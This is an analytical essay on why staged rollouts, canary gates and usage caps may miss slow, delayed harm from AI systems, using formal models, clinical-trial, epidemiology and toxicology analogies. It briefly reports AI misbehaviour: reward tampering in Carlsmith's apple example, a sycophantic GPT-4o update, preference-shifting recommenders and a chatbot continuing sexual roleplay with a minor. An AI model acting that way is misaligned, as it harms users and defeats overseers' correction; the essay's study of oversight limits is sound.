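# Delayed harm from AI systems and the limits of rate caps and staged rollouts

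## What is rate-based containment, and what does it assume?

Rate-based containment is meant to limit the damage from a faulty AI system. The developer caps how many people use the system in a given period, or how much measured harm to allow before stopping the release. The most common form is a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets the system first and larger shares get it later. Software companies developed this method for ordinary updates, where a fault usually shows within seconds or hours. Some of the harm that people fear from AI systems develops more slowly. Someone who relies on an AI system for months may lose a skill or come to want different things, and a community may lose some of its shared knowledge. It is much less clear that caps and staged rollouts help against such slow harm.

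A dispute about flawed objectives underlies this. Developers train or tune many AI systems to raise a measured score, such as user approval or time spent. Such a system is an AI optimizer, and the score is a proxy for what the developer really wants. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies this to AI, explaining that a proxy correlates with the intended behaviour, but optimizing the proxy can break the correlation, more so as the optimizer grows stronger. In one of his examples, an AI system earns reward for picking up apples in a simulated world, but the reward depends on where certain blocks are, and the system learns to tamper with the blocks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that economists are familiar with a closely related problem,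 in which an employer has to set incentives for someone whose work the employer can only partly observe.

One reply is that developers notice when a proxy score goes wrong, repair it, and limit the damage in the meantime. The correction lag is the time between a fault doing damage and its repair, and the reply works if that lag is short or if little can go wrong during it. The objection is that most containment measures respond to harm that has already appeared, so delayed harm does not trigger them until it appears.

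### The case for continual correction

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of both the worry and the reply. In the model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's score covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The human's utility is the sum of the four values, whose squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As an illustration, suppose the feed starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the optimizer shifts effort towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four values are 5. The proxy peaks when the values are roughly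 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and by then utility has fallen to about 14. More generally, the theorem shows that optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the human worse off without limit, provided that returns are roughly diminishing and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Correction changes the result. At regular intervals of length δ the human looks over the history of the world so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes nothing, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only in order to raise a scored one. They also assume that it changes the world at a rate below ε. The world then moves by at most εδ between reviews. If that distance is short enough that the attributes which mattered most at the last review still matter most, every step is an improvement. The robot must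 not change the world too quickly "relative to the time that humans take to react". (Without the no-waste assumption, the best outcome that the human can guarantee is zero, by switching the robot off at the start.)

This is a clear argument for rate limits, but it makes two assumptions about timing. It assumes that the human sees the world as it is at the moment of review, and that change stops as soon as the human sends the off signal. If the measurements are delayed, the human chooses a proxy for a past state of the world. If the harm itself is delayed, community well-being may still be 5 on the day of the review even though earlier use has already ensured that it will fall to 3, and switching the robot off will not prevent the fall. The model does not include this kind of committed harm, which will follow from exposure that has already taken place.

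### One staged release, step by step

No developer can review the whole state of the world, so in practice engineers compare groups of users or machines. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this canarying, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas, and defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change followed by an evaluation. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe the automated version, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. A single release goes roughly like this:

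1. A rollout tool installs the new version on a small part of the service, which becomes the canary group.
2. The rest of the service, or a sample of it, stays on the old version as the control group. Without a control group the engineers would have to compare before with after, and ordinary variation (a Monday against a Sunday, say) could hide the effect or mimic it.
3. Both groups run side by side for an observation period. Google's service needs at least five minutes of data, while Amazon's pipelines typically wait an hour or more after the smallest stage, according to Graphite, a maker of code-review software.
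4. Software compares the two groups on measures such as crashes and failed requests. Each check ends in a pass or a fail, and one fail is enough to fail the release. The standard is relative: the canary group must not do meaningfully worse than the control group.
5. After a pass, the tool promotes the release to a larger share and the cycle begins again. After a fail, it restores the old version or alerts an engineer. Rollback is also what OpenAI resorted to in April 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model.

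The rollout gate is the check between stages. Releasing in stages can greatly reduce the number of failed requests. In Google's worked example, the new version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but the canary release sends it only 5% of traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. The errors barely show on a graph of the whole service, and the engineers find them only when they plot the two versions separately.

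Three other kinds of limit often accompany staged releases:

- A blast-radius limit restricts how much of a service, or how many of its users, a fault can reach. It is an exposure cap, and AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*, from Amazon's cloud business, describes the same aim as limiting the "scope of impact".
- An error budget is the amount of failure that a team agrees to tolerate over a period, for instance one failed request in a thousand over a month. When faults have used up the budget, the team holds back further releases until the service recovers.
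- A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or reverses an operation when a measurement crosses a set line. The automatic halts and rollbacks in AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* do this job for deployments.

Error budgets and circuit breakers are observed-harm caps because they act only on harm that somebody has already measured. A blast-radius limit applies even if nobody has noticed a fault, but the decision to lift it usually depends on the same measurements.

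### The timing assumption

Two delays separate exposure from the moment when a gate could act. Latency, L, is the time from exposure until the harm exists in a form that someone could measure. Detection lag, D, is the time from then until someone recognises the harm and its cause. If W is the observation period, counted from when the canary group starts using the new version, the gate can stop a harmful release only if

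L + D < W.

Users who join the canary group partway through are observed for less than W. If a change does measurable harm after 60 days and analysts need another 15 days to recognise it, the change will pass a seven-day gate and even a 70-day gate, because the harm isn't recognised until day 75.

When the inequality fails, the gate returns a pass. Google's service has a third verdict besides pass and fail, but Davidovič and Beyer reserve it for cases where the monitoring infrastructure was unavailable, so the service has no verdict for "too early to tell". An error budget has the same gap, because a month in which the harm has not yet surfaced looks like a month with the budget unspent.

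Engineers know about milder forms of the problem. Google warns that its simple account assumes work that finishes in a few seconds, and that for slower jobs such as video encoding the canary must last at least as long as one unit of work. That rule is demanding when applied to people, because if the unit of work is a school term with an AI tutor, the canary has to last a term. Clare Liguori of AWS says in IPS News' *At Amazon, it's a 'hands-off' approach to continuous integration and continuous deployment* that the reason for waiting between stages is that the impact of some deployments is "slow burning".

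Google's arithmetic also assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. The canary keeps the number of exposed users low during detection, but only until the canary stage ends. Exposure then grows, whether or not detection has finished.

### Delayed harm and its neighbours

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines a delayed harm as "a harm whose cause has a non-immediate impact". The paper warns that even systems making low-stakes decisions can cause both delayed harm and systemic harm (harm embedded throughout a society), because actions that seem inconsequential individually can add up to something destructive and hard to repair. One of its examples is a recommender system trained to maximise engagement over a long horizon, which can favour recommendations that change what users want. If that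 change takes months, a comparison made on the third day of a rollout will not detect it.

Delay is easy to confuse with other reasons a gate might miss a harm, such as rarity, but the remedies differ. Rare harms can be caught with a larger sample. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a canary that handles 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of catching it, and one that handles 300,000 has about a 95% chance. A busy service may handle that many requests in minutes.

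Other harms are spread thinly across many people. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A slightly higher rent for one tenant looks like an ordinary market movement. An analyst could see the effect only by comparing many tenants' rents with those of similar tenants the algorithm didn't affect. Tracking a handful of tenants for longer would help much less.

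Masked harm already exists but stays hidden while the AI is in use. For example, a programmer may lose the ability to find bugs because an assistant finds them, but the loss doesn't show in the finished code until the assistant is unavailable. A test without the assistant would reveal it right away. Masking therefore lengthens D but doesn't change L, and the developer can shorten D by choosing a better test. A long L is harder to address, because until it has passed there is no harm to measure, only early signs at best. A real case may combine several of these features, and lost skill could easily be both delayed and masked.

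### Christiano's low stakes and Wentworth's broken loop

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano carefully formulates the continual-correction view in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, and only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, an AI system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining will catch up before anything irreversible happens.

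Suppose the system makes T decisions in sequence. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, assuming that the system acts well afterward, and let k be the retraining delay, counted in decisions. (Christiano calls k the "latency", which is a different quantity from L above.) The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall against a well-aligned one within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. With four times as many decisions, the bound on the total doubles and the bound on the average halves. The product ρk is the damage that the system can do before retraining, and the guarantee is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The proof covers convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but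 Christiano gives heuristic reasons to expect a similar result.

The feedback premise depends on delay, because retraining on last month's decisions helps only if someone can already tell which of them were bad. If nobody can tell until the harm surfaces, the effective delay is k plus L plus D. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover loosely puts the retraining delay at one to three months. With one month for retraining and a year before the harm is recognised, thirteen months of decisions are at risk instead of one, and the damage term grows thirteenfold. Christiano avoids this by noting that the training signal can be a judgement, made at the time, of a decision's expected consequences. He grants that the facts showing whether a decision was right may arrive only "years later", and lowers his goal to doing as well as an aligned system in expectation. So low-stakes alignment tolerates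 long latency if overseers can foresee slow harm, but is much less reassuring if they cannot. Christiano presents the setting as a subproblem to solve first and says that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand, so people who cite him to show that containment works are claiming more than he did.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, starts from the same engineering loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating. He argues that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives, so the dangerous cases are mostly those in which it fails. Several of the failures he describes have nothing to do with delay. Instant feedback on the chosen measure would not help a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages and gets software that fails silently. Nor would it help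 someone who asks an AI system for a garage fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether the design also makes a bomb.

Leaded petrol is the example that depends on delay. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have shown nothing wrong. Only a large-scale test lasting decades could have revealed the harm. Wentworth anticipates the objection that a threat to the whole species would be more conspicuous. He answers that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and that such damage can weaken a society's ability to respond long before anyone counts deaths. He does not claim that this particular scenario is likely.

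His premise that very late feedback is nearly as bad as none seems too strong as a general rule. Feedback on leaded petrol did eventually lead governments to ban it for cars, though decades late and after great harm. Even a sympathetic reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), claims little for iteration. It asks whether careful iteration could turn a partly controlled AI system into one that fully accepts correction, and still considers building a superintelligence this way reckless. For slower and less dramatic harms, the useful quantity is the damage done before feedback leads to a correction, which depends heavily on how many people are using the product by then.

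## How many people are already exposed when the first harm is seen?

Simple arithmetic gives the number of people who start using a system before anyone can see its first harm. That number is often far larger than the visible cases suggest.

### Harm that has appeared and harm on its way

Suppose r(t) people per week start using an AI system t weeks after launch, and a share q of them will eventually suffer some harm, such as a lost skill. The latency density f(u) is the fraction of eventual cases, per week, that become measurable u weeks after exposure.

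To find the harm appearing at time t, start with the people who joined at some earlier time s. They joined at a rate of r(s), a share q of them will come to harm, and a fraction f(t − s) of those cases surfaces now, because t − s weeks have passed. Adding this up over every joining time from launch until now, which is what the integral sign does, gives the rate at which harm appears:

h(t) = q ∫₀ᵗ r(s) f(t − s) ds

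Committed harm at time T leaves the latency out:

C(T) = q ∫₀ᵀ r(s) ds

This is q times the number of people who have joined by then. Monitoring can detect at most h. If the developer shuts the system down at time T, the total harm still rises to C(T).

The formulas treat each user's harm as determined on the day they join. But a user might avoid harm by stopping after a week or by recovering between exposures, in which case C is too high.

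### A capped release and a growing one

Suppose a developer admits 10,000 new users a week to a system that harms 5% of them, and the harm always takes 12 weeks to appear. Analysts need another 4 weeks to recognise it, and engineers need 1 week to stop the release. By then, the developer will have admitted 170,000 people over 17 weeks, of whom 8,500 will come to harm.

On the day the release stops, 2,500 cases are visible, because only the people who joined in the first five weeks have reached the 12-week mark. The other 6,000 appear over the following 12 weeks, although nobody new is joining. While the intake stays constant, the number of hidden cases stays at 6,000 from week 12 onwards, because it is always 5% of the people who joined in the last 12 weeks.

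Growth makes the hidden share much larger. Suppose instead that 1,000 people join in week 0 and the intake doubles each week. By the end of week 12, the first group's 50 cases have appeared. By then about 8.2 million people have joined (1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000, and so on up to 4,096,000 in week 12), so about 410,000 cases will occur even if the release stops immediately. For every visible case, roughly 8,000 more have yet to appear. If recognition and shutdown again take five weeks from the first case, 131 million people will have joined by the time the release stops.

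Hardly any product doubles every week for that long, but the ratio depends on how many doublings fit into the latency. If the intake doubles every four weeks, a 12-week latency contains three doublings, and the ratio settles at about eight committed cases for each one that has appeared.

Assuming a fixed latency also makes the example too pessimistic. Real latencies vary, and the people harmed fastest give an early warning. If half the cases took 6 weeks and half took 18, the average would still be 12. In the release that doubles weekly, 25 cases would then appear by the end of week 6, when only 127,000 people had joined and about 6,400 cases were committed. Those totals are much lower than with a fixed latency, but the early warning helps only if someone can distinguish the 25 cases from users who are doing badly for other reasons.

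### Which caps limit harm that nobody has seen?

An observed-harm cap responds to h, while an exposure cap limits r or its running total. The table applies both to the same fault, which harms 5% of users after 12 weeks. We assume that analysts recognise every case at once and that engineers stop the release at the end of the same week, which favours the observed-harm caps.

| Growth of the release | Limit | People exposed | Cases committed |
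|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling weekly from 1,000 | Stop at 1,000 visible cases | 131 million | 6.6 million |
| Doubling weekly from 1,000 | Stop at the first visible case | 8.2 million | 410,000 |
| 10,000 a week | Stop at 1,000 visible cases | 140,000 | 7,000 |
| Any | No more than 20,000 users in total | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering the cap on observed harms from 1,000 cases to one stops the release four doublings earlier. The cap can't be lowered further because no harm is visible before week 12, and the release grows unchecked until then.

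The limit of 20,000 users caps the number of people harmed even if nobody ever detects the fault. If the system harmed 20% of users instead of 5%, there would be 4,000 cases, and there could never be more than 20,000. The developer only has to count users to enforce the limit.

A cap on weekly intake gives a weaker guarantee, because the total keeps rising for as long as the release continues. If S is the time needed to stop the release, then holding committed harm to B cases requires a weekly intake of at most

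B / (q(L + D + S))

To limit the harm to 1,000 cases in the example, the cap would have to be about 1,180 new users a week, rather than 10,000. The developer has to guess the latency to set this cap. If the harm takes a year to appear, the same cap allows about 3,400 cases.

### Pipeline patients

Medical statisticians have dealt with the same problem for decades. In a group sequential trial, researchers analyse the results at planned points and stop early if the treatment clearly works or clearly doesn't, which usually saves patients from joining a trial whose answer is already known. Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, examine what happens when the outcome comes long after treatment begins. Each analysis then leaves out "pipeline" patients, who have started treatment but have no result yet. In the ASCLEPIOS trial of a stroke drug, which measured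 the outcome after 90 days, the monitoring board recommended closing recruitment once it had 140 responses. Another 89 patients still had incomplete records, and the researchers continued to treat and follow them.

The number of patients in the pipeline is the recruitment rate multiplied by the delay, just as the number of hidden cases in the capped release was the weekly harm multiplied by the latency. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) gives the example of a trial that recruits 8 patients a month and measures the outcome after a year. By the time the first 66 patients have results, another 96 have joined, and those 96 enrolled needlessly if the trial stops there.

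Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated how much the delay reduces the expected saving in patients. With 24 months of recruitment and a two-month delay, a five-stage trial loses about 34% of the saving if the recruitment rate is steady, and about 47% if it keeps rising. Once the delay exceeds a quarter of the recruitment period, at least half the saving is lost. In a real schizophrenia trial, the researchers planned to recruit 220 patients in seven months and measure the outcome after about six months. If the trial had three stages (its registration does not give the number), all 220 patients would have joined before the first analysis was possible, six more than a trial with no early analyses would have needed.

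Delay matters less if the aim is to finish sooner. Mukherjee and colleagues find that trials with interim analyses reach a conclusion earlier on average, even with a long delay. So a developer who monitors a rollout may well get an answer earlier than one who waits for a single final study, but still have exposed nearly everyone by then.

Hampson and Jennison's solution separates two decisions that a rollout gate usually combines. Researchers may stop recruitment at an interim analysis, but they wait for results from patients already in the pipeline before deciding whether the treatment works. In one illustration, a trial stops because its test statistic of 2.4 has passed the boundary of 2.3, but the pipeline results then lower the statistic to 2.1. Such reversals are rare in a well-designed trial, so the extra patients usually add to the number treated without changing the conclusion. Under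 the same rule, an AI developer could stop admitting new users on a suspicion of harm and decide later whether the harm was real.

Researchers can also shrink the pipeline. Hampson and Jennison cite a trial in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome at 12 weeks instead of 26 would cut the pipeline from 208 patients to 48. The formula gives the same figure (208 × ½ × 12/26 = 48). They add that slower enrolment delays the final decision.

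Trials are an easier case than AI deployment because researchers choose when to measure the outcome before they recruit anyone, so they know the delay. In *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements*, Baayen, Blanche and colleagues still describe the methods for delayed outcomes as less well established than those for immediate ones. A developer worried about users losing skills doesn't know how long the loss would take to appear and may not have decided what to measure.

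### Counting infections from AIDS cases

Epidemiologists in the 1980s had to estimate committed harm with a much longer latency. American researchers at a 1986 workshop had reports of 21,000 AIDS cases. Karon, Dondero and colleagues later estimated, in *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, that about 750,000 Americans were living with HIV at the start of 1986, or roughly 36 for each of those reported cases. The report's statistical appendix, from the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), gives a median of about ten years between infection and AIDS.

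The larger figure came from a method called back-calculation, which Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence*, credit to Brookmeyer and Gail. If I(s) is the rate of new infections at time s, and f is the density of the incubation period, then new AIDS cases appear at the rate

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ I(s) f(t − s) ds

as the review *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* sets it out. This is the formula for h(t) with infections in place of harmed users. Epidemiologists know A from case reports and f from earlier research, and they work backwards to I.

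The method works poorly for the recent past. Few people develop AIDS within two years of infection, so today's cases provide almost no information about last year's infections. The statisticians John Carlin and Andrew Gelman, commenting on a review of the method by Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, point out that infections could have jumped in the last year or two with little effect on observed cases. This limitation is especially serious for a growing AI release, because most of the users are recent.

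Back-calculation also needs the right incubation period. In 1987 it gave estimates from 420,000 to 1.65 million infections. When the rise in AIDS cases slowed that year, researchers had to ask whether fewer people had caught the virus several years earlier or whether the new drug zidovudine was delaying the disease. Karon and colleagues thought treatment could have contributed substantially. *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that projections had tended to be too high, mainly because new infections had fallen considerably. It found no evidence that the drug explained the errors. A developer who sees complaints level off may likewise be unable to tell whether the system is harming fewer people or the harm is taking longer to appear.

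Blood surveys provided a check, because researchers could estimate infections from the share of people with HIV antibodies without waiting for AIDS to develop. Karon and colleagues report a plausible range of 800,000 to 1.2 million infections from the surveys, and 650,000 to 1.4 million from back-calculation. Both ranges centre on about a million, and because the methods are so different, this is good evidence that the estimate was roughly right.

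An AI developer's logs can show when each person started using the system, whereas epidemiologists don't observe infection times, as Brizzi and colleagues note. But the developer still doesn't know q or f, and can't estimate them separately from early cases. If 50 of the first 1,000 users have come to harm by week 12, perhaps 5% of users are susceptible and all of them have already been harmed, or perhaps half are susceptible and only a tenth of the cases have surfaced. In the release that doubles weekly, the first reading implies 410,000 committed cases and the second implies 4.1 million.

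When the latency is well understood, a few cases can be enough to estimate roughly how large an outbreak is. *Estimating the Location and Spatial Extent of a Covert Anthrax Release* tests a form of back-calculation on simulated outbreaks. The first five cases gave the size of an outbreak to within an order of magnitude, with errors of up to 120%, and ten cases reduced the maximum error to 70%. But the latency of a new kind of harm from an AI system can't be learned from earlier outbreaks, because there haven't been any.

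### What does a rate cap buy?

The best argument for a rate cap is that it slows the growth of exposure while developers study the risk or prepare remedies, which is useful even if nobody sees the harm early. The developer can estimate in advance how much benefit people will miss by getting the system later. In the examples above, the capped release had exposed 170,000 people when it stopped after 17 weeks, compared with 131 million for the doubling release.

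*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) develops this defence in an economic model. Its main argument for a speed limit is that a regulator learns about the risk over time. The model can also account for the time needed for remedies by letting a technology change from bad to good. The rate of change may fall as the technology's scale increases, because harm is harder to mitigate in a large deployment. Limits that adapt to what the regulator has learned are still robustly optimal in this case. The paper notes that the wish to "buy time" for such measures is widespread among frontier AI laboratories. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts likewise said that staged deployment gives developers time to adapt their mitigations, though one concern raised was that it could give false assurance if it misses a major risk.

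The argument about remedies still largely holds when harm is delayed. A company can design exercises that maintain a skill, or a school can plan lessons without the AI tutor, before anyone has measured a loss. Delay weakens the argument about learning more, because a review held before the harm can appear has no outcome data.

Suppose the developer admits 10,000 people a week for eight weeks, sees no harm and then lets the intake double every week. The first cases still appear in week 12, and the release still stops after 17 weeks. By then 10.3 million people have joined and 515,000 cases are committed, about sixty times as many as if the cap had stayed in place. The eight capped weeks reduced the total only by delaying the growth. The cap limits committed harm to 8,500 cases only if it stays in place until analysts have recognised the harm and engineers have stopped the release.

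Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the developer gains from it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, finds that a pilot's smaller size is not enough to justify it. The capability it creates must be valuable enough to justify both the pilot's cost and the value forgone by not deploying fully. The model deals with a firm's own returns, not with harm to users, but the same test is sensible for a rollout. A capped stage too short to reveal the harm still postpones benefits just as much, so it is worthwhile only if the remedies or knowledge of other risks it provides make up for that loss.

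The total cost of a cap is also less certain than its defenders suggest. A developer can estimate the cost of one more week under the cap, but the number of weeks depends on the latency and the detection lag, which are unknown for a new kind of harm. If 10,000 people join each week and 5% of them are harmed, each week of waiting also leads to another 500 cases. A developer who mainly needs time to develop remedies would therefore do better to stop admitting people altogether than to keep admitting them slowly.

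## Does slower exposure mean less harm, or only later harm?

Caps on the number of users limit how many people a faulty system can harm. A developer or regulator can also limit how much each person uses the system, for instance to two hours a day. If the user recovers between sessions, a low enough limit keeps the harm small for as long as the use continues. If the user does not recover, the limit only delays the same harm, unless the user stops using the system first.

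### Three models of a personal dose

Suppose x is the amount of harm that a user currently carries, such as the extent of a lost skill, and each week of use adds u units. In the recovery model, harm also heals at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = u − kx

While the harm x is small, little of it heals, so it grows by nearly u a week. Healing speeds up as x grows, until it cancels the weekly addition and the harm levels off at u/k.

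For example, a user might receive a dose of one unit a week and have a recovery half-life of four weeks, meaning that the remaining harm would halve every four weeks if the user quit. The rate k is then ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173 per week, and the harm levels off near 5.8 units. If serious trouble starts at 10 units, this user never reaches that level.

In the accumulation model, nothing heals (k is zero), so only the total dose matters. The same user reaches 10 units in ten weeks, and halving the weekly dose delays this to week 20.

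| Weekly dose | With recovery | Without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Levels off near 11.5, passing 10 in week 12 | Reaches 10 in week 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |
| 1 unit | Levels off near 5.8 | Reaches 10 in week 10 |
| ½ unit | Levels off near 2.9 | Reaches 10 in week 20 |

Rationing use can also make accumulating harm harder to detect. Suppose the harm becomes measurable only after a person has used 10 units, and analysts then recognise it at once. If a rollout waits 15 weeks before expanding, they would detect the harm among people using one unit a week, because it becomes measurable at week 10. They would miss it in a pilot that limited each person to half a unit a week, because it would not become measurable until week 20.

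Even with recovery, a lower peak does not always mean less total harm. Each unit of harm lasts about 5.8 weeks on average before it heals, so twenty units of use cause about 115 unit-weeks of harm whether they are spread over 10 weeks or 40. Spreading them out makes the worst week milder, but the total falls only if people use the system less.

The threshold model combines the other two. Suppose harm heals as before while it stays below 10 units, but stops healing once it reaches 10. For example, someone who has forgotten most of a language may no longer know enough to practise it. If a user takes 40 units at one a week, harm peaks at 5.8 units and heals after the user stops. At two a week, harm reaches the threshold in week 12, and the user ends up with nearly 27 units of permanent harm from the same 40 units.

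The order of use also matters. Suppose a student uses one unit a week for twelve weeks, plus 8 more in a single burst. If the burst comes at the start, the harm begins at 8 and declines, because at that level more than one unit heals each week. If it comes at the end, it adds 8 units of harm to the 5 that have already built up and takes the student past the threshold. A limit on average use would apply equally to both cases, but a limit on use in any one week could prevent the second.

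So far the dose has been fixed, but harm might itself lead to more use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. People who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to be using chatbots at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95), and they later used chatbots more for companionship. This is only weak evidence of a feedback loop, since people who liked chatbots more to begin with might have used them intensively and kept using them anyway.

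If there is such a loop, a cap on personal use becomes much more valuable. Suppose each unit of harm adds 0.1 units to the weekly dose. In the recovery model, the harm then rises toward 13.6 units instead of 5.8, passing 10 in about 18 weeks. A cap of one unit a week would break the loop and hold the harm at 5.8.

### What toxicology suggests about pace

Toxicologists have long compared short, intense exposures with long, mild ones. Fritz Haber, a German chemist who worked on chemical weapons, proposed that the effect of a poison gas depends on its concentration multiplied by the time of exposure:

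C × t = constant

*Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide* explains that under Haber's rule, halving the dose doubles the time needed for the same effect. This matches the accumulation model. If the rule held for AI use, an hour with a chatbot would do the same damage whenever it took place, and a daily limit would only delay the harm. But the rule is unreliable at the extremes. *Beneficial and Detrimental Effects of Cytokines during Influenza and COVID-19* notes that very high concentrations kill early, while very low ones may have minimal effects.

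*Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, on a class of insecticides, gives a more general formula:

C × tⁿ = constant

When n is 1, this is Haber's rule. When n is below 1, slower exposure is safer. For instance, if n is ½, halving the concentration quadruples the time needed to produce the same effect, so the animal can withstand twice the total dose. The paper links values below 1 to poisons that bind reversibly to their targets, which resembles the recovery model.

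When n is above 1, slower exposure does more damage per unit of dose. If n is 2, halving the concentration lengthens the time needed to produce an effect by only about 41%, so the animal suffers the same effect from 71% of the total dose. The cancer researcher Hermann Druckrey and his colleagues found this pattern with several carcinogens. Something similar could happen to a pupil who never learns fractions because an AI tool does them. The pupil would struggle in every later week of algebra, and the damage would grow with time as well as with use.

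Short tests can also easily miss these slow effects. *Time-to-death approach* reports cumulative toxicity of a fungicide in honeybees that the standard ten-day test had missed. Toxicologists can look for such effects by plotting log dose against log time to death. A slope of −1 fits Haber's rule, and a steeper slope means that longer exposure does more harm than the rule predicts. For another pesticide, *Long-term field-realistic exposure to a next-generation pesticide, flupyradifurone, impairs honey bee behaviour* found a slope of −1.13, with a 95% interval from −1.49 to −0.70, and so could not reject Haber's rule. An AI developer could use the same method by randomly assigning users different weekly limits and recording how long each group took to lose a given amount of skill.

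An older formula allows for a safe level. *Reduced Life Expectancy Model for Effects of Long Term Exposure* credits it to Warren:

(C − C₀) × t = constant

Below the concentration C₀, no length of exposure produces the effect. The recovery model has a similar cut-off, because a user who takes less than about 1.73 units a week never reaches 10. A permanent daily limit on AI use makes the most sense if such a cut-off exists and the limit is below it.

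### Dose rate in radiation protection

Radiation protection cautiously assumes a linear no-threshold model, in which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. The model describes the chance of harm, whereas x above measured its severity. If AI use worked this way, halving everyone's use while doubling the number of users would leave the expected number of cases of harm unchanged, so a cap on personal use would reduce harm only by reducing total use.

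Experts disagree about whether a radiation dose is safer when delivered slowly. *Radiation dose rate effects* (Lowe, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reviews the correction factors that official bodies apply. The International Commission on Radiological Protection halves the solid-cancer risk estimated from Japanese atomic-bomb survivors when it applies the estimate to low doses or slow exposures. The US National Academy of Sciences proposed dividing by 1.5 instead. The World Health Organization made no reduction in its assessment after the Fukushima accident, and Germany's radiation protection commission abandoned the factor.

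Estimates from outside these bodies can be much higher. Tanooka (2021), in *Radiation cancer risk at different dose rates*, calculates a factor of 14 at environmental dose rates. His method uses the highest dose at which studies find no statistically significant increase in tumours, which can depend partly on study size. The risk-assessment software described in *ProZES* instead uses a distribution centred on 1, because studies of people exposed slowly to moderate doses provide no evidence of a lower risk per unit of dose.

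Even after decades of research with a well-defined dose, experts still dispute whether slow exposure is as harmful as fast exposure or several times safer. Much less is known about AI use, so it would be unwise to assume that spreading it out has a large benefit.

The timing of measurements can also distort comparisons. Lowe and colleagues describe an experiment on cell damage that compared slow irradiation with a short, intense dose. The results differed if the researchers gave the intense dose at the start of the slow exposure, but not if they gave it at the end. Comparisons of heavy and light AI users would have a similar problem. If both groups did the same amount of work with AI, the heavy users would finish sooner and have more time before being measured, either to recover or for delayed harm to appear.

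### What counts as a dose of AI?

Environmental economists distinguish flow pollutants, such as noise, which do most of their damage while they last, from stock pollutants, such as lead in soil, which accumulate with each release. Many pollutants fall in between, accumulating only when released faster than natural processes remove them. A chatbot that distracts a pupil during one lesson acts more like noise, while one that replaces months of practice may act more like lead. Reducing weekly use solves the first problem, but the second also requires a limit on total use or a way to repair the damage.

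None of these analogies establishes which model fits a particular use of AI. Radiation researchers can measure the energy tissue absorbs, but chatbot use has no comparable unit of exposure. A student might spend an hour with a chatbot asking for hints or copying answers. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user described a chatbot that continued a sexual roleplay after learning the user was underage. Ten minutes of such roleplay could be worse than hours of harmless storytelling.

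The American Academy of Pediatrics recently replaced set limits on screen time with guidance that considers the child, the kind of use and the family, according to Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*. In practice, most limits on personal use still rely on time because it is the easiest thing for a company to count and restrict.

### China's limits on gaming

The largest experiment with such limits is China's restriction on video games for minors. From November 2019, the government required online game companies to limit players under 18 to 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and to block them between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 it tightened the rules to allow play only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

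Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, examined about 7 billion hours of play in games made with Unity, a widely used development tool. They compared the 11 weeks before China's 2019 playtime rule with the 11 weeks after it. The share of player profiles with heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week, rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, which multiplied the odds by 1.14. The researchers had decided before the analysis that the odds would have to at least double for the change to matter in practice, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired. Heavy play rose more in several other countries over the same period, including Belgium and Sweden.

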